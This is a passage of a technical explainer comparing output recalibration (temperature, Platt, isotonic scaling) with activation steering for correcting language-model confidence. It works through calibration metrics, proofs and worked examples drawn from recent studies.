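# Activation steering and output recalibration: what each corrects in a language model's confidence, and whether they can be combined

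## What calibration is, how it is measured, and the two places to correct it

A language model's confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or ask the model to state it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Researchers have two main ways to improve calibration after training. Output recalibration adjusts the confidence number after the model has produced it, while activation steering changes the computation inside the model as it runs.

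Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a typical wrong answer in *Wired for Overconfidence*. Asked "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered "architect", but Feilden was a politician. In their set-up, the model then rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. If it wrote 90 here, that alone would be little evidence of poor calibration, since one in ten answers rated at 90% should be wrong. But across the thousands of factual questions in PopQA, the dataset that includes this one, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 49 percentage points.

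Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and a method can achieve it without any information about which answers are right. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The ACUTE Protocol* that if a model gets half its questions right, a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Constant confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones regardless of the absolute level of confidence. A score of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is miscalibrated by 0.25 on every answer.

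### Two kinds of confidence

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to sum to one. For free-form answers, which may have several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers do not get lower confidence just for being long.

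Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. It may be a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offer seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and map them to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. They also use a hybrid called P(True), in which they ask the model whether a given answer is correct and read off the probability of the token "true".

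Neither kind of confidence is a fixed property of the answer. Kim and Kang ran five open models on four question sets, then kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. After a bare question, the answers had a mean token-probability confidence of 0.149, which was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced them, the same answers averaged 0.732, which was above accuracy in all 20. Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends on which kind of confidence is measured and under which prompt.

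### Measuring it

The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the size of the bins:

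$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. We can work through this measure and the others with ten invented answers.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
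| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

Each confidence level falls in its own bin. At 0.9, three in four answers are right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.8, half are right, a gap of 0.30. At 0.6, none are right, a gap of 0.60. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.30.

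One weakness of ECE, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, mention among others, is its sensitivity to the choice of bins: overconfident and underconfident answers that land in the same bin cancel out. Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran's smooth ECE (smECE) does away with bins. At each confidence level $t$ it averages the errors of all the answers, counting those with nearby confidence most, and then adds up the absolute values over all levels:

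$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The confidence of answer $i$ is $c_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. The standard version of smECE sets the width from the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05, which keeps the results close to an ordinary ECE with bins of that width. For the ten answers, smECE is 0.30 at any width, because all three groups are overconfident and their errors don't cancel.

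The evidence so far suggests that the choice of estimator has only a small effect in practice. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) includes a reliability diagram drawn with both bins and a smoothed curve, and the two mostly agree. When Kim and Kang compared stated with token-probability confidence, changing the ECE estimator moved the difference between the two by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the prompt moved it by 0.287.

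The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.92, so the Brier score is 0.292. Lower is better, as with ECE, but the Brier score also penalises poor discrimination.

For discrimination alone the standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

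$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ count the right and the wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name refers to the area under a curve. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) describes this curve as a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, equal confidence in 7 and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 19.5/25 = 0.78.

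Replacing each of the three confidence levels with its group's accuracy changes 0.9 to 0.75, 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0. (In practice, one would fit this mapping on one set of answers and test it on another.) ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.175, while AUROC stays at 0.78 because the order of the answers has not changed. Assigning a confidence of 0.5 to all ten answers also brings ECE to 0, but gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. A near-zero ECE therefore doesn't show that a confidence score helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

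Kim and Kang's change of prompt raised the average AUROC of token-probability confidence from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling that keeps the order of the answers could not have done this. Stated confidence, which they held fixed, scored 0.702, so which of the two discriminated better on average depended on the prompt.

Subramani and colleagues introduced AUC-EURO, which measures how useful a model's confidence is for deciding whether to trust each answer. For each confidence threshold, it divides the payoff from trusting only the answers above the threshold by the payoff an oracle would get from trusting exactly the correct ones. It then averages this ratio over all thresholds. Scores run from 0 to 1, but for a model with 50% accuracy, an uninformative constant confidence of 0.5 already scores 0.75, so scores must be compared with that baseline.

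### What training does to calibration

A base model has learned only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers add instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses) and usually preference training, which rewards the responses that people, or a proxy for their judgement, prefer. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups, including OpenAI for GPT-4, reported that base models had well-calibrated token probabilities and that the added training made the calibration worse.

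The finding has held up on newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, raised ECE by another 0.027. The combined effect of tuning and the template varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

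Those figures are for token-probability confidence. The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, with ECE ranging from 0.17 to 0.52. After tuning, with the template, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The models had to rate all four options in turn, three of them wrong, so a model that gives every option a high number does very badly. These values are therefore not directly comparable with the ECE of studies that score only the answer a model chose. In a further experiment that bears on the cause, the same answer received a stated percentage 18 points higher on average when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's.

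Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which the reward models used in preference training favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so make guessing the better policy. One response is to change the training itself, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) does by optimising calibration directly during fine-tuning. Output recalibration and activation steering are instead applied to a model that has already been trained.

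### From question to answer, and where to step in

Put the Feilden question in multiple-choice form, with A for architect, B for politician, C for priest and D for soldier, and follow it through a transformer, the type of network behind these models. The software cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Every layer draws on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds something to each. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. At the last token before the answer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

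$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the four letters have logits 3, 1, 0 and 0, and one ignores all other tokens, the probabilities are 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. The model answers A with a token-probability confidence of 0.81, and it is wrong. The two methods step in at different points on this path:

tokens → layers and their activations (**steering**) → logits → softmax → probabilities and answer (**output recalibration**, on the logits or on the final confidence)

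Output recalibration needs a set of questions with the model's answers already marked right or wrong. It uses them to fit a calibrator, a function that takes the model's confidence or logits and returns a better calibrated value. Temperature scaling, the simplest, learns a single number. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it a strong baseline that adds little overhead and preserves accuracy. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are older and more flexible. All of these calibrators run after the model has produced its answer. For the Feilden question, a calibrator might lower the confidence from 0.81 to 0.45, but the answer would still be A.

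Activation steering needs access to the model's internal activations. The steering vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations, at some layer, on two contrasting sets of inputs. Zhao and colleagues contrast prompts that contain the model's own wrong answer with the same prompts containing the correct answer instead. Nikas and colleagues contrast ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites. While the model processes a new question, one multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations or subtracts it from them, and the remaining layers use the altered values. The model's weights do not change. Because steering acts before the logits are computed, it can alter the confidence, the order of the options and the answer itself.

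To state its confidence, a model that has already written its answer runs its layers again, with a request for a rating now in the text, and produces the tokens of a number. A temperature fitted to the logits of A to D does not change that number. Steering can change it, depending on the position in the text where it is applied. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B at one position after another with the answer held fixed. Steering at the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first logits, left stated confidence unchanged, but steering at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the line break cannot affect the probabilities of the answer tokens, because in a transformer of this kind later tokens cannot influence earlier ones.

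The two numbers also carry different information. In the same study, six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a separately calibrated confidence score, and that the two predictions were largely independent. However, Kumaran and colleagues could not change stated confidence by steering at that position, so a direction that a probe can read may not work for steering.

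## What rescaling the outputs can and cannot change: the mathematical argument

A calibrator's only input is the model's confidence or its logits, so it assigns the same calibrated confidence to two questions with the same logits, even if one is about nineteenth-century politicians and the other about arithmetic. Further limits depend on how many adjustable parameters the calibrator has and whether a higher input always gives a higher output.

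### The standard calibrators

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values even them out and lower values sharpen them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this single parameter surprisingly effective at calibrating models on most of their image and document datasets. The statistician David Cox had already used the idea in 1958 to test whether a classifier was calibrated, according to Mattei and Loureiro (2026) in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

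To choose $T$, one runs the model on a labelled calibration set and minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct option. Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the best value unless the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set. In that case, which is a real risk when the set is small, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1. At the best temperature, the cross-entropy expected from the model's rescaled probabilities equals the cross-entropy measured against the correct answers. This match holds only on average over the whole calibration set, so confidence on individual kinds of question can still be far off.

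Many of the other calibrators take a single number $p$, the confidence in the chosen answer. The parametric ones usually use its logit, $\ell=\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at $p=0.5$, positive above it and negative below. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a logit back into a probability. In the table, $K$ is the number of answer options and $M$ the number of bins.

| Calibrator | Calibrated value | Fitted parameters | The fit minimises |
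|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, single score | $\sigma(\ell/T)$ | 1 | cross-entropy |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(a\ell+b)$ | 2 | cross-entropy |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a\log p-b\log(1-p)+c)$ | 3 | cross-entropy |
| Histogram binning | $\theta_m$ for every $p$ in bin $m$ | $M$ | squared error |
| Isotonic regression | a step function of $p$ that never decreases | depends on the data | squared error |
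| Vector scaling | softmax of $w_kz_k+b_k$ | $2K$ | cross-entropy |
| Matrix scaling | softmax of $Wz+b$ | $K^2+K$ | cross-entropy |

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. That input is sometimes the raw probability instead of the logit. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that Platt scaling on the raw probability cannot leave scores unchanged, so it distorts scores that were already calibrated. Platt scaling on the logit leaves scores unchanged when $a=1$ and $b=0$.

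Beta calibration adds a third parameter. *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) describes the fit as a logistic regression with two inputs, $\log p$ and $-\log(1-p)$. The parameter $a$ mostly affects low scores and $b$ high ones, so the fit can correct the two ends by different amounts. With $a=b$ the formula becomes Platt scaling on the logit, and if $c$ is also zero it becomes temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes. Beta calibration can also leave every score unchanged, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) counts as an advantage because it avoids needless adjustment.

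Histogram binning and isotonic regression use no formula. Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. Isotonic regression also chooses the bin boundaries, and it never gives a higher score a lower value. One way to fit it is to sort the answers by score and merge neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as the score rises, until it no longer falls anywhere. Isotonic regression only makes sense if the scores are already roughly in the right order, an assumption that *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) states explicitly.

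Vector scaling gives each answer option its own multiplier and bias, and matrix scaling also lets the logit of one option affect the others. Matrix scaling has 20 parameters for four options, but 10,100 for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) report that their fit on CIFAR-100 failed to converge. They also warn that histogram binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit when calibration data are scarce. For the same reason, *From Uncertainty to Precision* recommends separate datasets for training the model, fitting the calibrator and measuring the result. Guo and colleagues assume that all three datasets come from the same distribution, and a calibrator fitted on one kind of question may fail on another.

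The ten invented answers from the previous section (three of four right at 0.9, two of four at 0.8, none of two at 0.6) show how much the extra parameters can matter. For simplicity, the calibrators in the table below are fitted and scored on the same ten answers.

| Calibrator | 0.9 becomes | 0.8 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.78 |
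| Temperature scaling ($T=3.7$) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.239 | 0.78 |
| Platt scaling ($a=2.1$, $b=-3.3$) | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.180 | 0.78 |
| Isotonic regression or histogram binning | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling can lower the average confidence only by moving the three values closer together, and it still leaves the average at 0.60 when accuracy is 0.50. Platt scaling spreads the values out and lowers them all, and its intercept $b$ guarantees that average confidence equals accuracy on the fitting set. A Brier score of 0.175 is the lowest that any function of these scores can reach, because there are only three distinct scores and each already equals the accuracy of its group. Lowering it further would require changing which answers share a score.

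### The top answer and the order of the answers

Suppose option $j$ has a higher logit than option $k$. Division by a positive number preserves the inequality, the exponential function is increasing, and both probabilities have the same denominator:

$$z_j>z_k\;\Rightarrow\;\frac{z_j}{T}>\frac{z_k}{T}\;\Rightarrow\;e^{z_j/T}>e^{z_k/T}\;\Rightarrow\;p_j(T)>p_k(T)$$

The option with the highest logit therefore has the highest probability at every temperature, so accuracy does not change. In the Feilden question, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, a temperature of 3 lowers the probability of "architect" from 81% to 44% and raises that of "politician" from 11% to 23%, but "architect" is still the answer.

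Chatbot users may know temperature as a setting that makes the text more or less random. With that setting, the model draws its next token from the rescaled probabilities, so changing the temperature can change the answer. Calibration keeps the answer and rescales only its probability.

Vector and matrix scaling can change the model's answer. For example, adding a bias of −2.5 to the logit for the letter A would turn the Feilden logits into 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, changing the answer to B, which is correct. But the same bias applies to every question, so while it helps if the model favours the letter A in general, it also turns some correct As into errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that among all calibrators that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top answer. With two options, Platt scaling can change the answer if it is applied to the probability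 of "yes", but not if it is applied to the confidence in whichever answer the model chose.

The argument about discrimination is similar. AUROC depends on confidence only through comparisons between a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$. If a map $g$ is strictly increasing, then

$$c_i>c_j\iff g(c_i)>g(c_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i=c_j\iff g(c_i)=g(c_j)$$

Every term in the sum keeps its value, so AUROC does not change. The same argument applies to temperature scaling of a single score, Platt scaling with a positive $a$, and beta calibration with positive $a$ and $b$, so none of them can make a confidence score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

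Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function, so it can give different confidences the same value and create ties. For example, if a model gets six of ten answers right at a confidence of 0.7 and four of ten right at 0.8, its AUROC is 0.40 because the higher confidence goes with the lower accuracy. Isotonic regression merges the groups and gives all twenty answers 0.5, which raises AUROC to 0.50. Ties can also lower AUROC on new data if the merged groups were originally in the right order for that data. Histogram binning doesn't have to preserve order, so it would give the two groups 0.6 and 0.4, which reverses their order and raises AUROC to 0.60. Both gains depend on the original order being wrong somewhere on the scale, so neither is possible if accuracy already rises with confidence throughout.

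### How a temperature can reorder questions

With more than two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question but not always the order of the questions. Consider two questions, each with four options:

| Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.5, −10, −10 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

At a temperature of 1 the model is more confident on the question with three equal rivals, and at 2 it is more confident on the one with a single close rival. To see why, write the top probability in terms of the gaps $d_k$ between the top logit and each of the others:

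$$p_{\text{top}}(T)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{-d_k/T}}$$

At low temperatures, the closest rival contributes most of the sum. As the temperature rises, every term approaches 1, so the number of nearby rivals matters more. Above a temperature of about 1.18, three rivals at a distance of 1.8 take more probability from the top answer than one at 0.5 and two at 13. Even a mild correction can therefore reverse which of the two questions gets the more confident answer.

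If the model is right on the question with the single close rival and wrong on the other, the higher temperature puts the pair in the right order; if the reverse is true, it puts them in the wrong order. A small change in AUROC after temperature scaling on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't indicate a calculation error. With two options, temperature scaling cannot reorder the questions, because each has only one gap, $d$, and the top probability, $\sigma(d/T)$, rises with $d$ at any temperature.

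### The floor under a single score

Temperature scaling of a single confidence score has a limit that more calibration data cannot remove. A score above 0.5 has a positive logit. Dividing a positive number by a positive temperature gives another positive number, and the sigmoid of a positive number is above 0.5:

$$p>0.5\;\Rightarrow\;\ell>0\;\Rightarrow\;\sigma(\ell/T)>0.5\quad\text{for every }T>0$$

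Raising the temperature moves a score above 0.5 closer to 0.5 but never below it. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 20% of them right. The fitted temperature grows without limit, confidence falls towards 0.5, and a gap of about 0.3 remains between confidence and accuracy. The same limit applies when the scores differ, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Any set of scores above 0.5 with an accuracy of 20% therefore has an ECE of at least 0.3 at any temperature.

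Platt scaling can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it because it has an intercept. With $a=1$ and $b=-3.58$, it turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.2. Beta calibration also has an intercept, and isotonic regression and histogram binning use the observed accuracy of 20% directly.

The lowest confidence that temperature scaling can reach also depends on what it rescales. If it has the logits of all $K$ options, raising the temperature moves the probabilities toward $1/K$, which is 0.25 for four options, so the confidence in "architect" could fall to 44%. If it had only the number 0.81, no temperature could bring it below 50%. This limit usually applies to stated confidence, because a model that writes "90%" provides no logits for the other answers. A comparison that uses only temperature scaling to calibrate stated confidence can therefore make output recalibration look much weaker than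 it is, especially on questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

### Questions that need opposite corrections

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of law and arithmetic questions. Its confidence is 0.9 on law and 0.7 on arithmetic, but its accuracy is 0.7 on law and 0.9 on arithmetic. The best temperature would be 2.6 for the law questions alone and 0.39 for the arithmetic questions alone. The best single temperature for the mixture is about 1.6. It lowers confidence on law to 0.80, which halves the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it lowers confidence on arithmetic to 0.63, which widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.27. The ECE falls only from 0.20 to 0.19.

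More flexible calibrators can help here because the two kinds of question have different scores. Histogram binning would give law questions 0.7 and arithmetic questions 0.9. Isotonic regression would give both 0.8, since it cannot reverse the order of their scores.

Rescaling cannot distinguish between questions that have the same score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of law and arithmetic questions, and the model's confidence is 0.8 on all of them, but its accuracy is 0.65 on law and 0.95 on arithmetic. Overall accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is zero and every calibrator will leave the scores unchanged. Yet the model is overconfident by 15 points on law and underconfident by 15 points on arithmetic. Using each subject's accuracy as the confidence would raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73, but this requires knowing the subject of each question, which can't be determined from the score.

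Letting the temperature vary from question to question can supply such information. Mattei and Loureiro mention several methods in which a neural network sets the temperature, and for language models that network can take the model's own activations as input. Each question keeps its top answer because its temperature is positive, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change, and so can AUROC.

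### Yes/no questions about cause and effect

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked twelve open models whether one variable directly causes another and compared the answers with six published causal graphs. In a medical example, exposure to a virus leads to infection, and infection leads to a positive test. If a model says that exposure directly causes the positive test, it has recognised a real connection but missed the step in between. The models called 40% of the indirect connections direct, and they accepted 36% of the direct connections when the question reversed cause and effect.

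Kumar and colleagues tested temperature scaling on the saved "yes" and "no" logits from two of the models. They divided the logits by a range of temperatures and recalculated the confidence without running the models again. For Gemma-4-31B, ECE and Brier score fell as the temperature rose, so its original confidence had been too high. The scores changed less for Qwen2.5-72B. Every answer stayed the same, as the proof requires. For example, if a model wrongly answers "yes" with logits of 6 for "yes" and 1 for "no", a temperature of 5 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.73, but the model still claims a causal link that the graph doesn't contain.

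The study demonstrates the mechanism more than it measures how well temperature scaling works. It shows results over a range of temperatures but does not describe choosing one on a calibration set and testing it on other questions. Its ECE squares the gap in each bin, so the values are not comparable with ordinary ECE. AUROC was "nearly unchanged", although with two options it should not change at all. Rounding is a likely explanation, because many of the confidences were so close to 1 that a computer may store them as equal, and a higher temperature separates them again.

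The floor at 0.5 would matter in this study too. When Gemma-4-31B had to reason step by step about Munin1, a graph of 186 variables from the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders, its logit-based confidence was close to 1 and its Brier score was 0.992, which together imply an accuracy of about 0.8%. That is also the share of variable pairs in Munin1 that have a direct link (273 of 34,410), so the logits apparently favoured "yes" for every pair. Two Qwen models have the same Brier score under the same prompt, which suggests that the result is at least partly due to how the logits were read. Even an infinite temperature, which would set every confidence to 0.5, would only lower the Brier score to 0.25. Platt scaling could bring it close to zero by giving every "yes" a confidence of 0.008. Those confidences would be well calibrated, but because they would all be the same, their AUROC would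 be 0.5 and they could not be used to pick out the few real links.

In the same study, Gemma's stated confidence on Munin1 had an AUROC of 0.013 with the shortest prompt, so right answers nearly always had lower confidence than wrong ones. This is probably because the prompt asked for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", and a model that correctly answers no may well add a number near zero. With the step-by-step prompt, which asked only for "confidence", AUROC was 0.871. No positive temperature can correct this reversed order, but Platt scaling can if the fit allows a negative $a$, which would raise the AUROC from 0.013 to 0.987.

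Logit-based confidence had a different problem, which was poor discrimination. Its average AUROC for the five largest models was 0.582, only slightly better than chance, and with two options neither a temperature nor any other increasing map can raise this AUROC. Kumar and colleagues got an average of 0.772 by asking each question with five different prompts and using the share of answers that agreed with the majority as the confidence. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the majority vote also changed some of the answers, and with only six graphs the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Any real gain in discrimination would have to come from the additional runs, which provide information that a single pair of logits lacks.

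## What adding a vector to the activations can and cannot change: the mathematical argument

A calibrator has to give the same confidence to two questions with the same logits. Steering acts earlier, on activations that still contain information the logits lose. It can therefore lead to different confidences for two such questions, even though it adds the same vector to both. Whether it does depends mostly on how much of the network comes after the layer where the vector is added.

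### Making and applying the vector

The usual recipe, difference in means, needs two sets of texts that differ in one respect, for example confident and hesitant answers. One runs the model on both sets, records the activations $h$ at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts:

$$v=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-}h_i^{-}$$

At strength $\alpha$, the steered activation is

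$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards the first set and a negative one towards the second.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built such vectors for traits like joy and topics like mathematics. They used 500 generated texts per set and averaged the activations over all tokens of each text. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two answer options and recorded the activation at the answer token. They randomised which letter went with which answer because the vector might otherwise encode only the difference between the letters A and B.

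The layer, token position and strength remain to be chosen. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token of the prompt, Tan and colleagues steer only the last one, and Zhao and colleagues steer the one just before the model writes its confidence rating. Strength has no natural unit because activations differ in length between layers and models, so Nikas and colleagues express it as a percentage of the average activation length at the chosen layer.

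Some variants steer smaller parts of the network. *IDEEA* (2026) describes adding a separate vector at each of the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) whose activations best predict the target concept. It also points out that, as in the basic method, each vector is limited by being the same for every input.

### How the change reaches the logits

Let $F$ stand for everything between the steered layer and the output, so that $F(h)$ is the list of logits. For a small step,

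$$F(h+\alpha v)=F(h)+\alpha\,J(h)\,v+O(\alpha^2)$$

The Jacobian $J(h)$ is a matrix with one row per logit, and each entry in a row is the rate at which that logit changes with one coordinate of the activation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses the same matrix to limit how far steering can move the output probabilities. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of the added vector's length, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes, so it is reliable only at low strengths.

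Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. For options A and B, the difference changes by

$$\Delta(z_A-z_B)\approx\alpha\,\bigl(J_A(h)-J_B(h)\bigr)\,v$$

where $J_A$ and $J_B$ are the rows for the two options. Both $\alpha$ and $v$ are the same for every question, but $J(h)$ generally isn't, because the later layers are nonlinear.

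Suppose the later layers of a toy network output the absolute value of one activation coordinate, $x$, as the logit gap between A and B. (Two standard artificial neurons can do this, one passing on positive values of $x$ and the other negative values with the sign reversed.) A question with $x=2$ and a question with $x=-2$ both have a gap of 2, so the model gives A a probability of 88% on each. Adding 0.5 to $x$ changes the gaps to 2.5 and 1.5, and the probabilities to 92% and 82%. No calibrator could have separated the two questions, because they had the same probability. But the separation only helps if $x$ is related to whether the answer is right. If the model is wrong on the first question and right on the second, steering has made it more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

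In real models, too, the effect of a vector depends on the question. Tan and colleagues steered two chat models on 40 datasets about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected, with strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, and fitted a line to this difference against steering strength. The slopes varied widely in every dataset. If the Jacobian were the same everywhere, steering would push every question towards the same letter by the same amount, so all slopes would have the same size and would be positive only where that letter marked the answer showing the trait. In the datasets where steering worked best, most slopes were positive even though each letter marked that answer equally often, which a fixed push towards one letter could not produce. In several other datasets, almost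 half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering towards the trait made the answer showing it less likely.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Steering worked best where the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and where the two sets of activations overlapped little along the line between their means. Both conditions can be checked before steering. Neither study measured calibration, but a vector meant to lower confidence may well raise it on some questions for the same reason.

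Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the prompt. In some datasets, the vector had a much larger effect when the matching answer was labeled B than when it was labeled A, even though the training data were balanced. Tan and colleagues note that calibrating the logits would not fix this. The algebra supports their claim, because adding a constant to the gap leaves its slope in $\alpha$ unchanged, and dividing the gap by a temperature makes the slope smaller without changing its sign.

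The same expansion applies to anything else the later layers compute. A vector chosen to lower confidence will also change the model's tone or its choice of facts if those respond to the same direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses this reasoning to choose statistics that might predict side effects, though it treats the linear approximation as motivation and relies on experiments for the prediction itself.

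### After the final normalisation: a fixed bias

Transformers rescale the last activation to a standard length before they multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W$. If one adds the vector after this final normalisation, only the matrix remains, and the calculation is exact at any strength:

$$z'=W(h+\alpha v)=z+\alpha Wv$$

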